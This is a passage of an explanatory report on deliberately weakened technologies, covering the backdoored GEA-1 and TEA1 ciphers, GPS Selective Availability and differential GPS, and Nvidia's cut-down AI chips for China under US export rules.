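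GEA-1 uses the key to fill three registers, which are short rows of bits, and combines their output to encrypt the data. Two of the registers hold 64 bits between them, but the way the cipher fills them leaves only 2^40 possible starting states instead of the expected 2^64 or so. An attacker can prepare a table of the third register's possible outputs, try all 2^40 states of the other two and look for a match in the table. This requires 65 bits of the cipher's output, which an eavesdropper can work out from the predictable headers of internet traffic. The search took 25 minutes on a cluster of four server processors.

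Beierle and colleagues had no document that ordered the weakness, so they tested whether it could be an accident. They generated a million random pairs of registers with the same lengths as the two in GEA-1. The worst of these pairs lost 9 bits of security, while GEA-1 loses 24. The 40 bits that remain are also suggestive, because a French decree of 1998 allowed people to use and import encryption without authorisation if an exhaustive search needed no more than 2^40 attempts. This evidence is circumstantial, since nobody has published the exact limit that GEA-1 had to meet, but an accident is very unlikely. XDA Developers' *Report insinuates that early mobile data networks were deliberately backdoored* adds that ETSI admitted the algorithm contained a weakness.

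The first public warning came in 2011, when the researchers Karsten Nohl and Luca Melette reconstructed much of the cipher and broke it on stage in less than 15 minutes. They did not publish the details. ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but Beierle and colleagues found that every phone they tested still supported it, including models from Apple, Samsung and Huawei released between 2016 and 2018.

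Hardly any network still used GEA-1 by then. In a survey of 100 operators, none preferred it, although 38 preferred no encryption at all. But a phone that supports GEA-1 also puts traffic encrypted with stronger ciphers at risk. An attacker can record a session encrypted with a newer cipher, set up a fake base station, repeat the network's original login request and tell the phone to use GEA-1. The phone then generates the same key and uses it with GEA-1, which is weak enough for the attacker to recover the key and decrypt the recording. In January 2021 the phone industry added tests to its certification scheme to make sure that new phones did not support GEA-1.

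### TEA1

TETRA is a European radio standard for police forces, armies, emergency services and industry. ETSI published the standard but kept its four encryption algorithms secret, showing them only to manufacturers and others who signed a non-disclosure agreement. Police and emergency services in Europe use TEA2, and TEA3 is for similar users elsewhere. TEA1 is for general use. It mostly protects infrastructure such as pipelines, railways and power grids, but some police and military forces outside Europe also use it.

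The Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted the algorithms from a Motorola radio and revealed its findings in July 2023. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) describes how TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits before encrypting anything. TEA2 and TEA3 have a similar design but keep all 80 bits, so Meijer and colleagues call the compression an "obviously deliberate weakening". A single graphics card searched all the 32-bit keys in 52 seconds. The attacker only has to listen, and can decrypt old recordings as well as live traffic.

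Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI group responsible for TETRA, declined to call the weakness a backdoor in the journalist Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. But he admitted that with a full 80 bits of security the cipher "wouldn't be exportable". He said that ETSI's cryptographers had designed it with help from government authorities, and that the group that ran the TETRA project learned of the reduced security only when it received the finished algorithm.

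Murgatroyd also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. This is hard to believe, because Goldberg's network could have tried every 32-bit key in under three minutes in 1997, if testing a TEA1 key took about as long. But he would have needed to know the algorithm, so in practice TEA1's users depended on the algorithm staying secret.

Fixing TEA1 would make it incompatible with existing radios. An operator who wants a stronger cipher must update or replace every device on the network, and cannot securely run the old and new ciphers side by side during the change. Alternatively, the operator can add another layer of encryption on top of TEA1.

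### Open and secret weakness

| Cipher | Key length users were told | Effective key length | Time until a public break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netscape export edition | 40 bits | 40 bits | About 1 year |
| GEA-1 | 64 bits | 40 bits | 13 years to a demonstration, 23 to a full analysis |
| TEA1 | 80 bits | 32 bits | About 25 years |

TEA1 had the shortest effective key in the table but lasted the longest. The specification of Netscape's export mode was public, so outsiders knew exactly what to search for, and once they had broken it, users who cared about security could switch to something stronger. TEA1's customers had no such warning, so a railway that believed it had an 80-bit key had no reason to pay for a second layer of encryption.

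The workaround and the substitute in the formula *L* = min(*W*, *S*, *R*) help only users who know they need one, so a government that wants to read foreign traffic gains a great deal by hiding the weakness. But it can't control who else discovers it. Meijer and colleagues argue that secrecy hinders academics, who obey the law, more than spies or criminals, who can steal a specification. Their own experience supports this. After they extracted the algorithms, they learned that researchers in Bochum had already obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and found the same flaw, but did not intend to publish it.

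Murgatroyd defended the arrangement by saying that customers are responsible for checking whether a product is secure enough. He said they should have inferred from the existence of several algorithms that some were stronger than others, and an ETSI spokeswoman added that manufacturers knew about the shorter key and could have advised their customers. Zetter replied that a manufacturer markets only the version a customer is allowed to buy, so the customer may never hear of the others, and Murgatroyd conceded the point. ETSI at first kept its replacement ciphers secret too, but published them in 2024, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*.

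Disclosing a weakness does not fully protect users either, because they can avoid the weakened product only while they can tell that they are using it. The export modes in TLS were never secret, but few people in 2015 could have known that their browser would still accept an export key.

Most of the people exposed were not the intended targets. The American rules were aimed at foreigners in the 1990s, but FREAK, Logjam and DROWN also put Americans at risk, including people who had never used an export product. GEA-1 affected ordinary phone users in any country whose operator chose it, when few websites used their own encryption. Foreign police and military forces may well have been the targets of TEA1, since intelligence services have obvious reasons to spy on them. Power companies and railways that used TEA1 were much less likely targets, and those in Europe could not switch to TEA2, which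 is reserved for public safety authorities.

Nobody knows how much damage the secret ciphers did. Murgatroyd said he knew of no attacks on TETRA, but listening to a radio signal leaves no trace, and an intelligence agency that had broken TEA1 would have had good reason to keep it secret.

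## How did GPS Selective Availability work, and why was it switched off?

Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites broadcast radio signals that a receiver uses to work out its position. The US military operates the satellites, and anyone can use the public signal for free. From March 1990 to May 2000, the government deliberately added an error to that signal, called Selective Availability, which meant a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. Surveyors and sailors could remove most of the error by using a second receiver at a known location, and the US Coast Guard built a network of such stations. The government switched the error off after the military showed that it could jam GPS in a war zone instead.

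### From travel times to a position

A satellite broadcasts the time at which its signal leaves, together with its own position in orbit. The receiver compares this time with the time of arrival and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. With a perfect clock, it would need only three such distances to fix its position. But receivers contain cheap clocks, and a clock that is wrong by a thousandth of a second puts every distance out by 300 kilometres. The receiver therefore uses a fourth satellite and solves four equations, one for each satellite:

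*r* = √((*x* − *X*)² + (*y* − *Y*)² + (*z* − *Z*)²) + *cb*

Here *r* is the measured distance to a satellite at (*X*, *Y*, *Z*), *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the error of the receiver's clock. The unknowns are *b* and the receiver's position (*x*, *y*, *z*). The receiver can solve for *b* because it is the same in all four equations. It can't solve for an error in a satellite's clock, which affects only that satellite's equation.

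GPS satellites send two kinds of code. Civilian receivers use the coarse acquisition (C/A) code, which has a published format. Military receivers use an encrypted code on two frequencies, and the encryption also makes it hard for an enemy to imitate the signal.

The designers of GPS expected the military code to be accurate to 10 metres and the civilian code only to 100. Tests of the first satellites showed that the difference was much smaller. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the Joint Chiefs of Staff responded in the late 1970s by recommending that civilian accuracy be limited to 300 to 500 metres. The Defense Department set the limit at 500 metres and changed it to 100 in 1983. To enforce it, the department gave the next generation of satellites a feature that could add errors, and activated the feature on March 25, 1990. The military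 originally called it "accuracy denial", according to Aviation Today, but renamed it Selective Availability when civilians began to use GPS.

### How the satellites added the error

Selective Availability made the satellites' clocks run slightly fast or slow in a constantly changing pattern, which engineers called dither, and could also make the satellites broadcast slightly false orbital positions. Both errors followed a secret code, so a military receiver with the right key could compute and subtract them. Without the key, a civilian receiver's calculated position wandered unpredictably even when the receiver was standing still. According to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points* (2000), the error varied in a way that kept users from quickly averaging it out.

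Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a satellite clock that is wrong by 100 nanoseconds puts the measured distance out by 30 metres. The National Research Council gave these typical errors in the distance to one satellite:

| Source of error | With Selective Availability | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability | 24.0 m | 0 |
| Delay in the ionosphere (the electrically charged upper atmosphere) | 7.0 m | 7.0 m |
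| Accidental clock and orbit errors | 3.6 m | 3.6 m |
| Receiver noise | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Reflected signals | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |
| Delay in the lower atmosphere | 0.7 m | 0.7 m |
| Combined | 25.3 m | 8.1 m |

The deliberate error of 24 metres corresponds to a timing error of 80 nanoseconds. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the largest error dominates it.

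The error in the receiver's position also depends on where the satellites are. If they are spread widely across the sky, an error in one distance shifts the calculated position only a little. If they are close together, the same error shifts it much further. Engineers multiply the distance error by a factor for this geometry, typically 2.0 for a position on a map. They then double the result to get a radius that contains the calculated position about 95% of the time:

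2 × 2.0 × 25.3 m ≈ 101 m

This matches the official limit of 100 metres. Without the deliberate error, the same calculation gives about 32 metres. Tests with the deliberate error switched off had found even smaller errors of 5 to 10 metres, depending on the receiver and the state of the ionosphere.

### Differential GPS

Civilian engineers soon found a way to cancel the error without the military key. They called it differential GPS.

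1. An operator sets up a receiver at a point whose position surveyors have measured precisely.
2. The station calculates its true distance from each satellite, using the orbital position that the satellite broadcasts.
3. It subtracts this from the distance its receiver measures. The difference is the error in that satellite's signal.
4. It broadcasts the errors by radio.
5. Other receivers in the area subtract them from their own measurements and then calculate their positions as usual.

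Suppose a satellite's clock adds an error *e* to every distance. A station whose true distance is *D* measures *D* + *e*, subtracts *D* and broadcasts *e*. A ship at distance *d* measures *d* + *e*, subtracts *e* and gets *d*. The error cancels whatever its pattern, so the station doesn't have to predict it or break the code. If the military had made the error larger, the same method would have removed it just as easily.

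The method also corrects for much of the atmospheric delay, because signals to two nearby receivers pass through almost the same air. Corrections become less accurate farther from the station, where the atmospheric delay and the effect of a false orbit differ. They don't remove errors that arise in the user's own receiver.

A correction also goes out of date as the error changes. The National Research Council calculated that a station had to send new corrections about every 10 seconds to keep the extra error within 0.2 metres. Dither changed the distance error with a typical acceleration *a* of 0.004 metres per second squared, and ½*at*² reaches 0.2 metres when *t* is 10 seconds. With the dither off, only the slow drift of the satellite's atomic clock would matter, and a correction every 22 minutes would be enough. Selective Availability thus made differential GPS more demanding to run, but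 an ordinary radio link could easily send corrections every 10 seconds.

Differential receivers were accurate to between 1 and 7 metres, according to the *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*. A military receiver with the key but no corrections was accurate to about 21 metres, so a civilian with a differential receiver could get a better position than a soldier with the full version. The main drawback was that a differential receiver cost several hundred dollars more than an ordinary one, and private companies charged for their corrections.

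### The Coast Guard's corrections

Ocean Navigator (2000) reported that the US Coast Guard set up its own differential GPS stations in the 1990s specifically to remove the error the Defense Department was adding. By 2000 they covered the East, West and Gulf coasts, the Great Lakes, many inland rivers, Hawaii and much of southern Alaska. The Federal Aviation Administration was also planning a system to send corrections to aircraft by satellite, so the government was paying both to weaken the signal and to correct it.

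Both agencies had good reasons, because ships need to know their position to within a few metres in a narrow channel, and aircraft need a warning if a satellite fails. A receiver can detect a faulty satellite by comparing it with several others, but an error of 25 metres in every signal makes a moderate fault hard to spot. An analysis for the National Research Council found that, with 21 satellites working, receivers in aircraft on one common type of landing approach could make this check 81% of the time with Selective Availability on and 91% with it off. The constant stream of corrections also took up radio capacity that the aviation system could have used for safety messages.

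Drivers and small-boat owners were more likely to rely on the plain signal. A car navigation system could be off by a block or two, or place the car on the wrong one of two parallel highways. The cruise ship *World Discoverer* struck a reef in the Solomon Islands the day before the White House announced the shutdown, and Ocean Navigator asked whether the degraded signal was to blame. Nobody could tell, because the ship's operator claimed the reef wasn't on the chart, in which case a perfectly accurate position wouldn't have helped.

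### The Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, less than five months after the military had switched on Selective Availability. American troops sent to the region had to navigate a desert with few landmarks, and GPS was ideal for this. But the Defense Department owned few receivers that could use the encrypted code. Scientific American puts the number of military backpack sets at 550, each costing $45,000.

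The department therefore bought thousands of small civilian receivers, which the troops called "sluggers". The National Research Council puts the purchases at more than 10,000 from several makers, but the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Evolution of GPS* describes an order for more than 1,000 in 1989 and wartime contracts for over 8,000 more. Some units and soldiers bought their own, and some soldiers had their parents mail them one.

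These receivers could not remove the error, so it would have misled American soldiers. The military set the error to zero in September 1990 and did not restore it until July 1, 1991. According to the National Research Council, the shortage of military receivers prompted the decision. Anyone on the Iraqi side with a civilian receiver also got the more accurate signal. The military switched the error off again at the start of its operations in Haiti in 1994.

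Selective Availability was meant to give American forces an advantage in war, but in the first major war after its introduction they were better off without it. This was partly because the military had too few receivers with keys, which it could fix by buying more. But an army will be tempted to use civilian receivers whenever they are cheaper and easier to get, and the error then harms its own side.

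### The dispute over its military value

Defense Department officials defended Selective Availability to the National Research Council's committee in the mid-1990s. They thought an enemy was much more likely to use the plain civilian signal than differential GPS, which requires more effort and technical skill. And if an enemy did use local correction stations, American forces could find and destroy them, or jam their broadcasts. Without corrections, the enemy would be limited to 100 metres. (The United States separately controlled exports of receivers that worked at a missile's speed and altitude.)

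The research institute RAND set out two further arguments in a report also titled *The Global Positioning System* (1995). If the error was always on, foreign militaries would be less inclined to build weapons that depended on GPS. If the government switched the error off in peacetime, restoring it in a crisis might be politically impossible, because civilians would by then rely on the better signal.

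The National Research Council rejected the department's case. In its view, any enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could also design and operate a differential station that was hard to detect. Such a station could guide cruise and ballistic missiles at least as accurately as the undegraded civilian signal. The Russian satellite system GLONASS, then nearing completion, was also about as accurate as undegraded GPS and had no deliberate error. The council called Selective Availability "a strategy that ultimately will fail".

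The two sides disagreed partly because officials were predicting what enemies would probably do, while the committee was describing what they could do. The committee accepted that enemies might not yet be using differential GPS. The error may well have hindered a poorly equipped force with shop-bought receivers. But the committee pointed out that a weapon accurate to 100 metres can still do a great deal of damage. In a war, American forces would therefore have to block the signal altogether, whether or not they had degraded it first.

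Blocking the civilian signal meant jamming it, using a transmitter to drown out the satellites' weak signals with noise. Jamming the civilian frequency leaves an enemy with no GPS position at all and makes differential corrections useless, while American forces can keep using their encrypted code on the other frequency. But most military receivers of the time had to lock onto the civilian code first to find the encrypted one, so jamming could have disabled American receivers too. The committee wanted the military to buy receivers that could find the encrypted code directly, and thought the military could train troops to operate under jamming in less than three years.

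The committee recommended that the government set the error to zero immediately and, after three years, give up the ability to restore it. RAND also wanted better jamming equipment and receivers, and agreed that differential GPS was undermining the case for leaving the error on. But it advised the government to keep the error until the military had demonstrated its countermeasures.

How long the error held anyone back depended on the user. Under the formula *L* = min(*W*, *S*, *R*), a surveyor faced almost no delay, because civilians were developing differential GPS at about the time the military switched the error on. Apart from the months around the Gulf War, a hiker with a cheap receiver had to wait for the shutdown ten years later. A hostile army could have obtained corrections early, but few outsiders can know which armies tried.

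### The shutdown

In March 1996 President Clinton approved a policy closer to RAND's advice. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) announced that the government intended to end Selective Availability within ten years, leaving the military time to prepare. From 2000 the president would review the use of Selective Availability every year. The Defense Department had to develop ways to deny GPS to enemies without unduly disrupting civilian users.

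The US government switched off the error after the first review. In memos later released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026), the president's advisers Samuel Berger and Neal Lane reported that Defense Secretary William Cohen believed the error had "minimal military utility", far outweighed by the benefits of a better civilian signal. Cohen saw little risk that enemies would exploit GPS, and the military could now block the signal within a region if necessary.

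Clinton ordered the shutdown on April 28, 2000. Shortly after 04:00 UTC on May 2, just past midnight in Washington, the errors disappeared from all the satellites within a minute or two. Monitoring stations in Antarctica, Siberia, Kenya and China recorded the change at the same moment.

| Test | Error on | Error off |
|---|---|---|
| Official estimate, radius containing 95% of positions | 100 m | about 30 m |
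| Fixed station in Kentucky, radius containing 95% of positions | 45.0 m | 6.3 m |
| Moving vehicle in south-east England | not tested | 13.8 m on average, 32 m at worst |

The Kentucky figures come from *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, which compares May 1 with May 3. The Kentucky station used two frequencies to correct for the ionosphere, which an ordinary civilian receiver couldn't do, so the English test that Lopez reported in Flight International is probably closer to what a driver experienced. Even with the error on, the Kentucky station did much better than the official 100 metres, so the government's published limit was a cautious promise that understated the accuracy at some sites.

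### Why the government gave it up

Differential GPS made Selective Availability less useful, but it doesn't explain the timing of the shutdown. Surveyors had been correcting the error for about a decade, and the government had known since at least 1995 that a competent enemy could do the same. The military had less to lose by switching Selective Availability off because these corrections had already removed part of its advantage.

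The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) put the number of civilian users at more than 4 million and the market at $8 billion, and predicted that the market would double within three years. Officials expected the end of Selective Availability to bring better car navigation, faster ambulances and cheaper equipment for companies that would no longer need corrections. But the economic gain from accuracy alone is uncertain, since RAND had found in 1995 that falling prices did much more than accuracy to increase sales of receivers.

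Concern about rival satellite systems was another reason. A joint study by the National Research Council and the National Academy of Public Administration, which Lopez reported in 1995, concluded that the deliberate error made foreigners doubt that the United States would keep GPS available to the world. By 2000, European governments were considering their own system, Galileo. Berger and Lane told Clinton that a decision at that point might influence them, and wrote, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development." Europe built Galileo anyway. The Europeans were concerned that a foreign military controlled the signal, which switching off the error did not change.

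The best explanation for the timing is that the military now had a replacement. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, said the government was acting because the department had proved it could deny GPS to enemies in one region while others kept using it, according to Nextgov's *Clinton lifts GPS blinders* (2000). RAND had proposed this condition, and the 1996 policy had partly adopted it. Many observers had expected the error to last until 2003 or 2004, and they suspected other motives, including a conference on radio frequencies in Istanbul and Vice President Gore's election campaign. Berger and Lane mentioned neither in their memo to Clinton, but advisers were unlikely to cite the campaign in a memo about national security.

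Because each satellite serves a large part of the Earth at once, the military could not mislead an enemy in one country without also misleading sailors and pilots everywhere. (Lopez wrote in 2000 that the military could reapply the error to a single region, but the government's *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) contradicts this.) A jammer affects only the area around it, and the military uses it only in a conflict, so civilians elsewhere lose nothing, but those inside the area lose the signal entirely.

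Two White House staff members, Betsy Pimentel and Charles Huettner, told Berger and Lane that the decision was "not risk-free". They added that the expected GPS-guided enemy weapons had not appeared. Their absence suggested that the threat was small, which supported the shutdown. But Selective Availability may instead have discouraged foreign armies from building such weapons, as its defenders had argued. No public evidence shows which explanation is right.

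### The end of the option

Clinton ordered the Defense Department to do nothing that would prevent it from restoring the error. The satellites kept the feature, so the military could have degraded everyone's signal again at short notice, much as the provider of a hosted AI model can tighten its safeguards. Officials said publicly that they had no intention of ever degrading the signal again.

Manufacturers still had to prepare for Selective Availability. Aviation Today reported that aviation systems needed complicated software to handle an error that no longer existed, and that manufacturers would struggle to test this software without a degraded signal. The US invasion of Iraq in March 2003 tested the government's promise. The government announced that it would keep providing the best possible civilian service during conflicts and that it could deny GPS to enemies within a theatre of war,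 according to *Special Notices Regarding GPS Selective Availability* (2003).

The Air Force nevertheless planned to include the feature in its next generation of satellites, GPS III. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation* reported that in 2007 an advisory board led by James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, warned that the plan was making other countries distrust GPS. That September, the government announced that it would buy the GPS III satellites without Selective Availability. Any later president could have reversed the original decision, made seven years earlier, with an order, but undoing the 2007 decision would require new satellites.

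## How were Nvidia's chips for China cut down?

Nvidia weakened its chips for China in two ways because the United States changed what its export rules measured. The A800 and H800, sold to comply with the October 2022 rule, had slower connections between chips but no known loss of computing power. The H20, sold to comply with the October 2023 rule, had 85% less computing power than the H100 but full-speed connections and faster memory. The H20 is a poor chip for training AI models but can outperform the H100 at some of the work of running them.

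### What an AI chip does

An AI model's computation is mostly multiplying its weights by numbers that represent text or images and adding up the results. A chip's computing power is the number of these calculations it can do per second. The chip must fetch the weights from its memory before using them, and its memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can do this. Its interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which it can exchange data with other chips.

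In training, a chip processes a large amount of text at once. It can use each weight thousands of times after fetching it from memory, so it spends most of its time calculating, and computing power matters most. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which have to combine their results at every step. If the interconnect is slow, the chips sit idle until the results arrive.

Running a finished model, called inference, has two stages. The chip first processes the user's whole prompt at once, which again depends mostly on computing power. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the chip must fetch all the weights again but does only one multiplication and one addition with each, so it spends most of this stage waiting for data from memory. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that memory bandwidth is often more important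 than computing power for inference, whereas training needs plenty of both. The interconnect also matters if the model is too big for a single chip.

### The A800

The October 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it had an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second and a computing score of at least 4,800. Exporters calculated the score by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it was working with.

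Chips work faster with shorter numbers, which are less precise. According to the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Chinese A800 GPU's Performance Revealed*, the A100 can do 624 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, or 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers. Its score is the same either way:

624 × 8 = 312 × 16 = 4,992

Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which a chip can reach only when it can skip many zeros in its calculations. The Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to ignore these higher speeds.

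The A100 was 4% over the computing limit and exactly at the interconnect limit, which fits McGuire's description of the rule as a ban on chips at least as capable as the A100. Nvidia could have escaped the rule by making the A100 calculate slightly slower. It instead cut the interconnect to 400 gigabytes per second, which had the advantage of also working for the newer H100, a chip far above the computing limit.

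Tom's Hardware reported a claim by the Chinese website MyDrivers that the A800 ran at 70% of the A100's speed. The article gave no test results, and Nvidia had no reason under the export rule to slow the chip's calculations too. The claim may refer only to the interconnect, since the A800's 400 GB/s is about 67% of the A100's 600 GB/s.

The effect of a slower interconnect depends on how much time the chips spend exchanging data. Suppose that on A100s each step of a training run takes 100 milliseconds of calculation followed by 30 milliseconds of data exchange. On A800s the exchange takes 45 milliseconds, so the step takes 145 milliseconds instead of 130, or 12% longer. If engineers can get the chips to exchange data while they are calculating, the A800s may lose no time.

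### The H800

Nvidia did the same to the H100 in early 2023. Data Center Dynamics relayed a Reuters report that the new chip, the H800, had about half the H100's interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia confirmed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it, but refused to give the exact differences. Data Center Dynamics put the H800's bandwidth at around 300 gigabytes per second. The fastest H100s have 900, so half would be 450, but either figure complies with the rule.

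The H800 exposed a serious flaw in the 2022 rule, which set no limit on a chip's computing power as long as its interconnect stayed below 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 scores 15,840 on the government's measure of computing power, more than three times the A100's score, and Nvidia apparently did not reduce this in the H800. Chinese companies lost access to the A100 in autumn 2022, but about half a year later they could legally buy a chip with three times its computing power. The AI developer DeepSeek was one of the buyers and used H800s to train its best-known models.

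### "Cannot be programmed to exceed"

The 2022 rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second. Without the words "or are programmable to have", Nvidia could have sold ordinary A100s with a software setting that slowed the interconnect. Buyers might then have changed the setting back, much as people used Fortify to unlock the strong cipher in Netscape's export browser.

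Nvidia's statement that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit closely follows the wording of the rule. This is Nvidia's claim about its own product, but the company had good reason to get it right, because a chip that buyers could speed up would have needed a licence from the start.

Even if the claim is true, it concerns only one kind of workaround. An A800 owner who couldn't speed up the interconnect could still buy more chips, buy the full versions from smugglers, or rewrite the training software so that the chips exchanged less data. Rewriting the software was especially promising because the slower interconnect was the A800's only important limitation, so a company with good engineers could recover much of the lost performance this way.

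### The October 2023 rule

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the interconnect test but kept the computing limit of 4,800. This was enough to stop sales of the A800 and H800, because both chips had always exceeded that limit.

The bureau named its measure of computing power total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

Here *M* is the number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The formula doubles *M* because chipmakers count this as two operations. The bit length, *b*, is the length of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. The 2022 rule had used the longest number going into or coming out of the operation, and companies complained that they could calculate the score in several ways. For example, the product of two 8-bit numbers can need 16 bits, so one reading of the rule would have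 doubled a chip's score.

The second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The rule sorted data-centre chips as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Needs a licence, which officials will presumably deny |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Needs a licence, which officials will presumably deny |
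| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Allowed if the exporter notifies the bureau and it does not object |
| 1,600 or more, but below 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Allowed if the exporter notifies the bureau and it does not object |
| Other combinations | | Free of these limits |

The bureau gave itself 25 days to consider each notification, and military customers could not use this route. The bureau exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, unless their TPP was 4,800 or more.

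### How the H20 fitted under the limits

The new rule took effect on November 17, 2023. Eight days earlier, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three chips that complied with the rule. The H20 was the most powerful, and the L20 and L2 were smaller.

Tom's Hardware lists 8-bit speeds of 1,980 trillion operations per second for the H100 and 296 trillion for the H20. These speeds already count each multiplication and addition as two operations, so the TPP is:

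H100: 1,980 × 8 = 15,840

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20's TPP of 2,368 was only 1.3% below 2,400, the point at which the density limit becomes much stricter. At 2,368, a chip avoids the notification requirement if its density is below 3.2, which takes an area of more than 740 square millimetres. At 2,400, the density must be below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres. If Nvidia had made the H20 1.4% faster, it would have needed twice as much silicon to stay below the density limit.

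Nvidia made the H20 from the same large piece of silicon as the H100. The density formula counts the whole area, including parts that do no useful calculations, so a big chip with most of its computing power removed gets a low score. A smaller chip of 400 square millimetres with the same TPP would have needed a full licence. The rule still made the H20 much less attractive for training, since it takes almost seven H20s to match the computing power of one H100.

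### Why the H20 can beat the H100

Nvidia had to reduce only the H20's computing power. According to Tom's Hardware, the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second. The H100 has 80 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes per second. The export rules no longer included an interconnect test, so the H20's interconnect runs at 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice as fast as the A800's, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*.

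For example, suppose a model is writing an answer and has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, which take up 70 gigabytes. For each new token, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes and do 140 billion operations. If the chip serves several users at once, it can read the weights once for all of them, but it must do the calculations separately for each user.

| Time needed for each round of new tokens | H100 | H20 |
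|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 20.9 ms | 17.5 ms |
| Calculating for 1 user | 0.07 ms | 0.47 ms |
| Calculating for 100 users | 7.1 ms | 47 ms |

A chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower task determines its speed. With one user, the H20 and H100 both spend nearly all their time reading. The H20 finishes in 17.5 milliseconds and produces about 19% more tokens per second. With 100 users, the H20 needs 47 milliseconds for its calculations, while the H100 still needs 20.9 milliseconds in total. The H20 is faster up to about 44 simultaneous users.

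These figures are correct only if both chips reach their advertised speeds, which chips rarely do in practice. They also leave out the data that a chip stores about each conversation and reads again for every token. The chip can't reuse one user's data for another, so faster memory is an advantage in long conversations. The H20 also has more room for this data, with 26 gigabytes left after loading the weights, compared with 10 on the H100.

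Patel and colleagues wrote that the H20 was over 20% faster than the H100 at language model inference. They may have calculated this from the specifications too, since it is close to the 19% in the example and they published it before the H20 entered mass production. The Institute for Progress repeated the figure in its case against selling the H20 to China. But the figure can't be true of all inference, because the H100 is much faster at processing long prompts and at serving many users who have short conversations.

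### The six chips compared

The table gives the fastest common edition of each chip. It assumes that Nvidia changed only the interconnect in the A800 and H800.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Interconnect (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 | Until autumn 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 | November 2022 to autumn 2023 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 3.35 | 900 | Blocked since autumn 2022 |
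| H800 | 15,840 | 3.35 | About half the H100's | About March to October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 | From 2024, interrupted in 2025 |
| H200 | 15,840 | 4.8 | 900 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

The H200 is essentially an H100 with better memory. It has faster memory than the H20 and nearly seven times the computing power, so the H20 has no advantage in either training or inference.

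### The missing limit on memory

Neither rule limited memory bandwidth. The 2022 interconnect test explicitly excluded it by counting only data going to or from chips "other than volatile memories". AI chips keep a model's weights in volatile memory.

This omission mattered less in 2022 than it did later. The Institute for Progress argues that officials wrote the controls when inference played little part in developing the most advanced models. Developers have since begun to use inference for producing training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Newer models also give better answers if they first generate a long chain of reasoning. A chip that is good at inference can therefore help a developer build a better model, even if it is too slow for the rest of training.

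In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind used in AI chips, when it was sold separately, but Nvidia could still export it as part of an H20. The Institute for Progress suggested either restricting data-centre chips that contain such memory or adding a limit on memory bandwidth. The first option would be simpler because officials could reuse the existing definitions, but a numerical limit would be easier to adjust as chips improved.

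Officials eventually restricted memory. After they effectively barred the H20 in 2025, Nvidia planned another version with less memory to meet the new limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China*. The January 2026 licensing rule also limits memory bandwidth, but not tightly enough to exclude the H200.

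## Did the cut-down chips hold back Chinese AI, and why did sales stop?

Chinese developers trained strong models on Nvidia's degraded chips, but they never had as many chips as they wanted. DeepSeek made up for much of the H800's slow interconnect with better software. By 2026, several Chinese companies had apparently also used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US government did not allow them to buy. The US government then began approving sales of the H200, which is stronger than any of the degraded versions. The Chinese government kept most of the H200s out, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November 2026.

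### How DeepSeek trained V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model V3 in December 2024. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days with every chip running. DeepSeek valued this at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour per H800. The figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and buying the chips costs far more. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time.

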